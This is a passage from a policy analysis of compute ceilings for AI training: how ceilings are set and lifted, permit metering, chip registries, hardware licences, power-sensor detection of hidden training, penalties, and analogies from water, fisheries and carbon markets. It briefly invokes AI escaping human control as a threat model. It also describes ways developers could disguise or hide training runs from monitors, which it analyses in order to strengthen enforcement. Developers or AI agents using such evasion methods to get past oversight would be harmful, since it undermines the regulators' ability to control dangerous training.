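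Expert review can respond to sudden jumps and to evidence that does not fit a formula. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose convening a panel regularly and letting regulators act quickly on its advice. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act instead of a new law. But experts can be slow or divided, and companies will lobby them. At g = 6 the ceiling loses about 14% of its proper value each month, so even a short dispute does harm.

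The remaining option is to keep the ceiling until someone proves that a larger model would be safe. *Keep the Future Human* would require developers of the most capable systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety before they start, each giving a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as in aviation. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to take the risk. But no developer can support such a number for a frontier model, so for now the rule would work as a ban. It also wouldn't lower the ceiling as algorithms improved.

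These rules work better together. A schedule could lower the ceiling every quarter by default, with the index correcting the rate and an expert panel able to order an immediate cut. The ceiling would then keep falling even if the experts could not agree or the index data arrived late. Proof of safety is a better test for raising the ceiling.

### Who may lift the ceiling

The office that collects the revenue should not have the power to raise the ceiling or set the number of permits. A national law could let an independent safety agency lower the ceiling immediately but require a vote of the legislature to raise it. Competition from abroad would still put strong pressure on the legislature to raise the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

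Under the proposed treaty, the head of a technical body could change the ceiling at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Raising the ceiling permanently would be hard, since both countries would have to agree. But either country could also veto an emergency cut, which would then lapse after 30 days. It would be safer for a cut to stay in force until both countries voted to reverse it.

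Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether: a research field that has solved alignment problems (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The list is sensible, but "consensus" needs a definition before anyone depends on it. Otherwise, governments will be able to cite whichever experts support their preferred decision, whether that is to lift the ceiling or keep it.

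### Exemptions for safe uses and for one international project

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could also authorise runs above the ceiling for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations, unless a council member objected. Another version required a two-thirds vote of the council. The stricter rule seems better, because a general model labelled as medical could be approved under the looser one.

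Specialised models will rarely need the exemption. *Keep the Future Human* puts the compute for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is within MIRI's free tier. But Aguirre warns that a narrow system can be dangerous, and would put an expert virology model in a stricter tier.

A much larger exemption would let one international project train models forbidden to everyone else. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium of this kind, and *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through a single international body. Supporters hope that countries would have less reason to race if they shared one project, and that its researchers could learn how to make larger models safe.

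*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Miotti co-wrote, does not mention the consortium, and one commenter argued against ever adding it. The commenter wrote that if developers can safely exceed the ceiling, countries will want to do so for their own projects, and that if it is unsafe, it is unsafe for the consortium too, because an AI that escapes human control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The commenter also expected people to accept a rule without exceptions more readily than one that reserves the most powerful AI for a privileged group.

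That objection is strong if the main danger is losing control of the model. It is weaker if it is theft, misuse or haste, because a single project could have better security, no customers and no competitor to beat. The project would also have to include the main rivals. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could house such powerful AI without inviting attack, since other countries would see it as a threat even if its owners kept it under control.

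If governments create an exempt project, they could give it a higher ceiling rather than no ceiling. The project might train a model three times larger than anyone else's, spend a year studying it, and then ask all the member governments for permission to go further. Without a ceiling, how far the project went would depend entirely on the judgement of the people running it, who would be under pressure to show results.

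### The jump after the ceiling rises

A ceiling on each model does not stop companies from buying chips, so the longer it lasts, the more compute they can put into a single run when it ends. Suppose a developer has just enough compute for a 10^27 FLOP run when the ceiling takes effect, and its compute then grows 4.1-fold a year, the median in Kumar and Manning's forecast. After three years it could do a run of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, 69 times the old limit. If algorithmic efficiency also rose sixfold a year, that run's effective compute would be about 15,000 times that of the original run, or about 1,900 times if efficiency rose threefold a year.

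Without a ceiling, developers might have reached the same point after three years, but they would have released several generations of models on the way, so researchers would have seen new dangers in weaker systems first. Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A is about the same build-up of hardware.

The calculation probably overstates the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for their largest runs, and they would need much of their capacity to serve customers. Engineers would also need time to learn to manage a run 69 times larger than any they had attempted. But even a tenth of the estimated jump would take safety researchers far beyond the models they had studied.

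A regulator can reduce the danger by raising the ceiling in steps. If the ceiling has been falling to offset better algorithms, the regulator can first stop lowering it, which lets the permitted capability rise even though the largest run stays the same size. The regulator could then allow threefold increases, each at least six months after the last and only if the new models pass their tests. With compute still growing 4.1-fold a year, developers would need more than five years to reach the largest run they could afford.

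Steps are possible only if governments stay in control of the process. If a treaty collapses, every former member can use all its chips at once, and each will expect the others to do so. MIRI's treaty would keep existing chips in use and let monitored factories make more, because people would still want to run older models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves less time to stop a country that breaks out. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan because they considered it more politically realistic, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to compensate for the lost time. A cap on total compute would be a compromise between these two plans, since companies could keep the chips they have but could not keep adding to them.

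## Metering compute and enforcing the limits

To enforce any of the three tiers, the regulator has to know which chips a permit holder uses and how much computation they perform. Suppose a developer owns 4,000 H100s, rents more from a cloud company and plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Before training, it must register and file a declaration. Metering, reconciliation and an audit follow, and then a penalty if the developer has cheated.

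### The life of one permit

When a developer registers, it names its ultimate parent company, affiliates and cloud accounts, and lists the serial number and location of every AI chip it owns. The chips' seller files the same serial numbers, so the developer can't leave any out unnoticed. If the developer later sells a chip, it and the buyer both record the sale.

The developer then declares the run before training starts. Erben and colleagues compare several times for doing this and recommend the point when the developer commits chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before the start. By then it can estimate the total compute well. A company planning a data centre knows 3 to 12 months ahead how much compute it will have, but little about the model. The developer would file the number and type of chips, the share of full speed it expects them to reach, and the shortest and longest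 likely duration.

That is early enough to bill the company but too late to enforce a ceiling, because the regulator would have only days to refuse the run. For very large runs, the law should also require notice when the company orders the capacity. Some developers may keep updating one model without starting a new run. Erben and colleagues propose that these developers file when they commit to a programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

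During the run, the developer logs its chip-hours and how close the chips come to full speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement tools, reports that H100s already contain counters for operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against a dishonest owner. The cloud company keeps a separate record of chip-hours because it bills for them.

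Quarterly reports are enough for charging, since the regulator can send a late bill, but they would be far too slow near the ceiling. A cluster of 320,000 H100s performs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so a developer with approval for 9 × 10^26 could pass the ceiling of 10^27 about nine days after using up its allowance. The regulator needs daily readings for runs of that size.

At the end of the year, our developer declares a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company's bills show 35 million chip-hours, which is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of full speed. Cloud use therefore accounts for the whole declared total, but the developer also owns 4,000 chips that could have performed another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer says those chips were idle. Running them all year would have used about 46 million kilowatt-hours, so an electricity bill for close to that amount would contradict the claim. The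 developer would then owe another $5 million at the illustrative rate.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's own estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A permit office would have to be much stricter, because the gap here is only twofold. They also warn that comparing a developer's figures with one another can't expose a consistent lie. Cloud records help because they come from someone else, but they are less reassuring when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

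For the audit, inspectors pick chips and declared jobs at random. The law could divide the evidence among the tiers like this:

| Tier | From the holder | From others | Regulator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free baseline | A yearly total, only from holders of more than about 400 H100-equivalents | Cloud companies' reports of customers nearing the baseline | Occasional random checks |
| Paid increments | A declaration before each large run, and chip-hour logs | Cloud bills, chip sellers' records and electricity bills | Compare the totals and audit a sample |
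| Close to the ceiling | Early notice, daily readings and full training records | Data-centre records, outside sensors and staff reports | Approve the run beforehand and stop it if necessary |

### Which tools are ready

Ansari rated how close each tool was to practical use in April 2026, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | They leave out chips that developers own |
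| Physical inspection | Usable now | It takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Near term | Customers can divide work among several companies |
| Chip registry | Near term | Older chips may be hard to trace |
| Software checks of chip location | Near term | They show where a chip is, not what it does |
| Metering built into chips | Needs research | Development could take up to 4 years, and wide deployment another 4 |
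| Cryptographic proof of what a developer trained | Needs research | Nobody has a secure and efficient method |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Needs research | Whoever issues them can switch off other people's chips |
| Runs that start only with several parties' keys | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The tools that are ready suit the paid tier, where the regulator mostly has to check bills, but a ceiling that rival countries could trust would need several tools that are not ready.

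A cloud company checks its customers much as a bank does, by finding out who they are, who owns them and what they want the compute for. It can also keep a running total of chip-hours and warn the regulator at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. A 2023 US order required identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the US government imposed stricter checks in January 2026, as part of its plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must vet their customers, show that those customers vet theirs, and send the chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests.

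A registry is more useful if the regulator can confirm where the chips are. In the cheapest method, servers at known locations send a chip a coded question and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

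The United States may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for detecting diversion. The department could choose location signals, inspections or other methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reported in December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress has not yet passed.

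The bill would help a permit office locate chips abroad, but it doesn't cover domestic chips or the work any chip does. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the House committee's text calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

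### Re-running samples of declared work

An inspector who has located a chip must also find out what it was used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips record evidence of this themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector checking that chip would ask the developer which declared training run had produced the fingerprint, then repeat parts of that run to see whether the results matched, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original.

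Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If a share q of the developer's chips hold evidence and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s uses 3,800 of them at full speed for a month, which is enough for about 10^25 FLOP. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,800 will hold at least one from the run, so q, the share of all the developer's chips that hold one, is about 3.6%. Checking 63 chips at random then gives a 90% chance of catching the run. Checking at that rate for a year takes about 770 checks.

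Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of checks needed is proportional to the world's total compute and inversely proportional to the size of the run to be caught. On the same assumptions, enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors, and a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would take two or three.

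Those small numbers depend on technology that doesn't exist yet and on a complete list of chips. A fingerprint is evidence against a developer only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs at least twice as large as the limit, and a regulator that wanted to intervene earlier would have to set the trigger lower. AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, and some would need an exemption until inspectors can tell that work apart from training.

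### Licences that chips check for themselves

A chip could also be built to run only with a permit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence as a small file that allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time its operations. The regulator signs the file cryptographically. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't used the licence before, and counts down the remaining cycles as it runs. At zero it stops until its owner supplies another licence.

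Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 roughly a week. At 40% of full speed, the chip would perform about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, so a paid increment of 10^24 FLOP would require around 4,000 such licences. The conversion is approximate because cycles measure time, and a chip uses up its allowance even while it waits for data. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them.

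The design needs firmware that owners can't replace or roll back, and secure memory to record used licences. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has these features. In April 2024 Petrie thought a firmware update could be ready within a year. Two years later Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as a subject for research.

Firmware alone would not stop an owner with the equipment to tamper with the chip physically, though tampering with thousands of chips would be hard. A single faulty release could also remove the limits. Petrie compares them to the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of its graphics cards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends similar firmware against smuggling, but as a supplement to export controls, because it would only reduce the number of smuggled chips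 that work.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, adds a maximum built into the hardware that no licence can exceed. A licence under this maximum resembles a paid increment under a hard ceiling, but the maximum applies to each chip separately. A developer could keep 320,000 chips within their individual limits and still perform a run above 10^27 FLOP. To enforce the ceiling, the office that issues the licences has to add them up before issuing them. It also has to guard its signing key, because anyone who holds the key can issue licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

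### Power sensors tested in 2026

Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems, since the owner doesn't control them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

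This is impressive for a method given no examples of cheating, but the test used one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to watch a sample of chips, or respond only when alarms occurred on many chips at once. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work, and if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can expose some bad recordings, but not all, by running known training to see whether the alarm goes off.

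Metering the power use of a whole data centre would be less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated data. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but with a full day of readings they detected at least 87% of the runs.

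In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same held for a run of 10^25 FLOP, hiding it would add $13 million to $37 million in chip rental. The fee on such a run is $1 million, so the disguise would not be worth using to avoid the fee, though a developer might use it to break the ceiling. The simulation still needs checking against a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

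### Combining several kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six layers of verification for an agreement between rival states. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should eventually be able to expose a violation without the others.

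If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But failures are often related. If every layer starts from the same incomplete list of data centres, they will all miss any data centre that isn't on it.

Baker and colleagues think that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers develop and test them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, although their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A permit law could pay whistleblowers for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar share of an AI company's penalty could persuade an engineer to risk their career.

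### Finding chips that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, divides enforcement into three problems: keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, finding existing chips that owners have hidden, and stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. They consider new chips manageable because few factories make them, and monitored sites manageable because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as ceilings drop.

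Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Epoch knows the location of far fewer, because its map of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

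Data centres that nobody is hiding can mostly be detected if they hold at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

On the usual assumptions, 10,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. They would need almost eight years to reach the 10^27 ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, but only three days to reach MIRI's 10^24. Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing the higher ceiling, but hardly at all in enforcing the lower one. If the regulator lowered the higher ceiling sixfold a year to offset better algorithms, that ceiling would fall to 3.1 × 10^25 in less than two years and lose this advantage.

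Concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and how rival states would check each other's enforcement.

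*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that monitoring would miss small secret data centres, but argues that it would still keep forbidden methods out of the largest ones. That is a substantial benefit, because a developer limited to small hidden sites would have far less compute than one that could use its declared chips.

### When penalties deter

Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. If a company cares only about money, a penalty deters it when

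p × F > G,

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by cheating. If a violation is worth $200 million and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $800 million. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $800 million only for a company with turnover of about $27 billion.

Better detection is often more useful than a larger fine. If inspectors caught 80% of violations instead of 25%, a penalty just above $250 million would be enough to deter them. A start-up worth $300 million might be able to pay that, but it could not pay $800 million, and bankruptcy would limit its loss. Regulators can also be given the power to penalize executives personally and revoke the company's permits.

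Fines can work well for enforcing fees. The developer that hid the use of its own chips would save $5 million, so a penalty above $20 million would deter it even if the chance of detection were only 25%. If it cheats anyway and is caught, the regulator can recover the unpaid fee with interest.

The gain from breaking the ceiling could be much larger. At the same odds, it would take a penalty above $80 billion to deter a developer that expected to earn $20 billion from a forbidden model. Some developers might not care about any fine if they believed the model would make them more powerful than the government. A fine also couldn't recover copies of the model that had already spread.

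The regulator therefore has to stop the run before it finishes. It can require approval in advance, release chip time in weekly portions, and cut the power if the meter readings stop or are inconsistent. Penalties are still useful for earlier offences, such as refusing entry to inspectors, moving chips without permission or falsifying meter readings. The law should punish these heavily even if inspectors never prove that a forbidden run took place. Otherwise a developer near the ceiling would do better to obstruct an inspection than to cooperate.

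### Privacy, trade secrets and off-switches

A regulator with all this evidence would know a great deal about AI companies and possibly about their customers. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, developing privacy-protecting methods and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover. They would also apply controls before any harm occurs only when the risks are serious enough to justify them. A hard ceiling might meet that standard, but a rule meant only to raise revenue would not.

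Bills and chip counts are the least intrusive evidence, because they can show that a customer used a million chip-hours without revealing what anyone typed into a chatbot. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules in Plan A to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors. Its guess is that regulatory annoyance for AI chips would rise from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries.

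The comparison is persuasive about registering large companies, but according to the same essay, drug controls also cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. A slow permit office could similarly delay useful research. One remedy is to approve paid increments automatically if the regulator hasn't answered within ten days, while requiring explicit approval for runs near the ceiling.

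Companies have more reason to worry when inspectors examine the training itself, because data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. In Shavit's design, the chip's fingerprint is a hash, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. Inspectors would do the re-runs on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, without seeing the model or data directly. A company could also keep inspectors out of its data centre by removing its storage drives and sending the chips to a neutral site. Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet any sensors or interception devices before installation.

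An off-switch is harder to accept. It would let whoever controls it shut down hospitals' and businesses' AI services as well as dangerous training runs, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one government from acting alone, but it could let one government block an urgent shutdown. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Until someone does, a national law could limit remote shutdown to clusters large enough to exceed the ceiling, and let their owners appeal to a court within days.

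## What other tiered regimes show

Outside AI, governments have used free allowances, rising charges and fixed limits for decades. Water tariffs, fishing quotas and carbon markets show how people respond to allowances and prices, while nuclear and naval agreements show what happens when rival states accept hard limits.

### Water in South Africa

Since 2001 South Africa's national policy has been to give households 6,000 litres of free water a month, enough for eight people to use 25 litres each a day. Durban had introduced the same allowance in 1998. According to the Council of Canadians, a campaign group, 6,000 litres was also the point at which charges would just cover the cost of billing. A compute regulator could apply the same test to its free baseline.

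Above the free amount, the price rises in steps. *Norms and Standards for Tariff Setting, 2024*, as reproduced on acts.co.za, sets out the rules in force since April 2026. Suppliers that meter each home can comply by setting at least three price blocks. The first block must cover at least 6,000 litres and may be free. The price of basic use should recover the average cost of supply, and the top block should cost enough to discourage waste.

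Cape Town adds a physical limit. The city gives the free 6,000 litres a month only to poor households, according to its page *Water and sanitation rebates and concessions*. If such a household uses more than 15,000 litres a month for three months despite written warnings, the city fits a disc that reduces the flow to a trickle for a year. The trickle still supplies about 200 litres a day, which adds up to the free allowance over a month, according to the city's *Restrictions for indigent excessive water users FAQs*. A regulator could likewise slow a data centre to the free baseline instead of switching it off.

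The disc is meant for people who can't pay. Outside droughts, richer households can normally keep buying water at the top price. A compute ceiling has to stop the users who can pay most. Cape Town came closer to that during its long drought, when it restricted all users to the level of basic needs (Muller 2023, *Water and welfare*).

The free allowance affects what people pay more than how much they use. Szabó (2015), in *The Value of Free Water*, studied the monthly bills of about 60,000 households in a poor suburb of Pretoria from 2002 to 2009, while the supplier tried 20 different tariffs. A 10% price rise reduced use by almost 10%. But in Szabó's model, removing the free water hardly changed the households' total use, so the allowance worked like a cash grant.

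Szabó calculated that the same subsidy would do more good if it lowered the price of the next few blocks instead of making the first one free. The gain to the median household would be worth 10% to 20% of its spending on water. Fewer households would use very little water, because some now limit their use to stay within the free amount. A free compute baseline would probably discourage use less at the illustrative flat rate, which adds little to the cost of chips. At a rate high enough to slow AI progress, small developers might well limit their use to stay within the baseline too.

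Boland and Whittington (2000) reject most of the case for rising block tariffs in *Water Tariff Design in Developing Countries*, arguing that they tend to be inefficient and unfair and to make revenue unstable. In later modelling, reviewed in *Water Tariffs and Subsidies* (WaSH Policy Research Digest, 2016), Nauges and Whittington found that these tariffs also do badly at directing subsidies to the poor. One reason is that several households may share one meter, and therefore one allowance.

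Boland and Whittington would charge a single price per litre of water and give each customer a fixed rebate. Applied to compute, this would produce almost the same bills as a free baseline with one flat rate above it. At $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP with a rebate of $1 million, a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP pays $1 million, the same as if the first 10^25 were free. The two schemes differ only below the baseline, where a permit holder could receive cash if the regulator paid out unused rebates. That would reward people for registering companies with no computers, so a compute rebate should only reduce a bill. The criticism of rising blocks therefore applies to a schedule with several rates, but hardly at all to a free baseline with one rate above it.

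Politicians also find it hard to keep the cheap block small. In La Paz it covered 30,000 litres a month, five times the South African amount, according to SSWM (2019), an online guide to water management. AI companies would have the same reason as water customers to lobby for a generous baseline, and far more money to spend on lobbying.

South Africa's biggest failure has been supply. Pipes reached 95% of households by 2018, but only 65% had reliable service. The records are also poor. Muller notes that 7.5 million households with piped water said in surveys that they didn't pay for it, while municipalities recorded only about 3 million free supplies. A compute regulator that didn't keep track of its free tier couldn't tell whether the baseline was helping universities or sheltering companies that had split up.

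### Do customers notice the steps?

Rising prices discourage use only if customers consider the price of the next unit. Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, tested this in Californian cities split between two electricity companies. Similar households in the same city paid different block prices, and the companies changed their prices at different times between 1999 and 2007.

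Ito found that households responded to their average price, the total bill divided by total use, and not to the price of the next unit. If they had responded to the next unit's price, many would have stopped just before a price step, but Ito found no such clustering, even at steps where the price rose by more than 80%. Heavy users therefore reacted to a price well below what their last unit cost, and the rising tariff may have slightly increased total use compared with a flat rate. Ito adds that a fixed credit on the bill would also weaken the incentive to save, which is a problem for Boland and Whittington's rebate.

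With a compute charge, the same mistake would matter most for developers just above the baseline. At the flat rate, a developer that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP owes $500,000, an average of about $33,000 per 10^24 FLOP, but each additional 10^24 FLOP costs $100,000. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP the average is about $97,000, so a large developer would make nearly the same decision using either the average or the marginal price. Companies that spend millions of dollars on chips also have accountants, so they are less likely than households to confuse the two prices.

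Evidence from other households is mixed. Szabó found that families responded to complicated water prices when water took up a large share of their income. In *Misunderstanding nonlinear prices*, Shaffer found that most electricity customers in British Columbia responded to the price of the next unit. A small group mistakenly thought the higher price applied to everything they used, and cut back so far that their loss was equivalent to 10% of their yearly electricity spending. A compute regulator could cheaply prevent such mistakes by printing the price of the next 10^24 FLOP on every statement.

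### Fish in New Zealand

New Zealand's fishing rules combine a quota with a charge for exceeding it. The government sets a yearly commercial catch limit for each stock, usually one species in one area. Companies own shares of the limit, and these shares entitle them to catch a set amount each year. The limit for the main stock of hoki, a white fish, is 110,000 tonnes, so a company with a 2% share may land 2,200 tonnes or sell part of its entitlement.

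Fishers can't fully control what they catch. If they exceed their entitlement, they can buy more entitlement from someone else or pay a "deemed value" for each extra kilogram. The standard rate rises as the excess grows, according to the July 2026 version of the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fisheries (Total Allowable Catch, Total Allowable Commercial Catch, and Deemed Value Rates)* notice (2015).

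| Catch above entitlement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Basic rate |
| 20–40% | 120% of basic rate |
| 40–60% | 140% |
| 60–80% | 160% |
| 80–100% | 180% |
| Above 100% | 200% |

A fisher entitled to 100 kilograms who lands 150 pays NZ$58 if the basic rate is NZ$1 a kilogram. Some stocks have their own scales. For hoki, the rate is 90 cents a kilogram up to 2% over the entitlement and NZ$1.30 beyond that.

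Sanchirico and colleagues (2005) compared five fishing-quota systems and described New Zealand's as controlling catch through both price and quantity. Fishers there paid fees, called deemed values, on catch not covered by quota. This catch equaled about 1% of the total limit for the median stock and more than 5% in most years for the stock at the upper quartile. The system therefore allowed a little excess catch for most stocks but let a minority go well over their limits.

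Higher rates seem to have reduced deliberate overfishing. Fisheries New Zealand's *Deemed Values Working Group Final Report* (2020) puts payments at about NZ$10 million a year until 2007, when the government changed the rules partly to stop deliberate overfishing. Payments then fell by about half. The drop is reasonable evidence that fishers respond to price, but they may also have thrown more fish overboard without reporting it.

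The rate is hard to set because it must be high enough to keep fishers within their entitlements, but not so high that it gives them a reason to dump the excess catch illegally. Dumping reduces the excess recorded in official figures, even though the fish still die. A very high charge for excess compute could similarly lead developers to hide their usage, so the regulator should check cloud bills more carefully whenever it raises the charge.

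Some fishers paid the deemed value even when it was close to or above the price of the fish, because they would otherwise have had to stop catching a more valuable species. A developer that had already spent $140 million and was near the end of a 10^26 FLOP run would be in the same position, and might pay far more than the usual rate for the last few percent. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk with Flexible Catch Balancing Policies*, a modelling study, suggests raising the charge above the sale price when the total catch exceeds its limit. In its simulations, this controlled overfishing without reducing overall efficiency.

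Fishers can also go bankrupt before they pay. They owe an interim charge each month and the rest at the end of the year, and the government refunds the interim charges if they later find enough entitlement. The working group worried that a company could fish heavily while paying the lower interim rate and then enter liquidation, so it recommended setting all interim rates at 90% of the yearly rate. Fishers who owe more than NZ$1,000 lose the right to fish until they pay, according to the ministry's *Current Deemed value rates* page. A compute regulator could also bill monthly, since a start-up may have little left to seize once it has trained its model.

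Seventy-four stocks, mostly shellfish and eels, also have a hard limit. Fishers who exceed their entitlement by more than a set margin may not fish in the area. But officials issue the ban in the middle of the month after a breach, and it takes effect at the start of the month after that. The limit therefore has no effect in the last two months of the fishing year. A large training run could pass a compute ceiling within days, so a compute regulator can't use the same procedure.

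New Zealand's fishing rules handle the free tier better than the 2025 US chip rule did, because they count free use toward the total limit. One stock of kahawai, a coastal fish, has a total limit of 2,220 tonnes, of which commercial boats may take 1,075. The rest covers recreational fishing, Māori customary fishing and other deaths caused by fishing. A compute regulator with a total cap should estimate what holders will use within their free baselines and subtract that from the cap before selling any permits.

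Until 2001 fishers could also convert quota for one species into quota for another at official exchange rates. These conversions added more than 60% to the catch limits for bluenose and elephant fish in at least one year. Some fishers used them to target species for which they held almost no quota. A compute scheme with separate permits for training and inference would encourage the same behaviour if holders could convert one into the other.

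Fisheries differ from compute in two ways. Much of the excess catch is accidental, whereas a developer plans a training run and can stop it, so the developer needs a much smaller margin for error. A fish stock can also recover from a year of overfishing if fishers take less the next year, but a developer that exceeds the compute limit keeps the model it trained.

### Carbon in Europe and California

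The EU's carbon market started in 2005. Governments issue a fixed number of tradable allowances, each of which lets a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The market generally covers fuel-burning plants only if their combined capacity exceeds 20 megawatts. Governments may also leave out sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year if they regulate those sites in another way.

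A site in the market needs allowances from its first tonne, unlike the holder of a free baseline. At €70 an allowance, covering 25,000 tonnes costs €1.75 million. The equivalent controls on small sites and the free allowances for larger ones reduce the jump in cost when a site enters the market. A compute law would need something similar if holders lost their exemption on crossing the baseline.

At first governments gave companies nearly all their allowances, mostly on the basis of past emissions, and they gave away too many because they had little verified data. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions were below the number of allowances. Within weeks the price fell by more than half from about €30. By the end of 2007 an allowance was worth a few cents, because companies couldn't save it for the next period.

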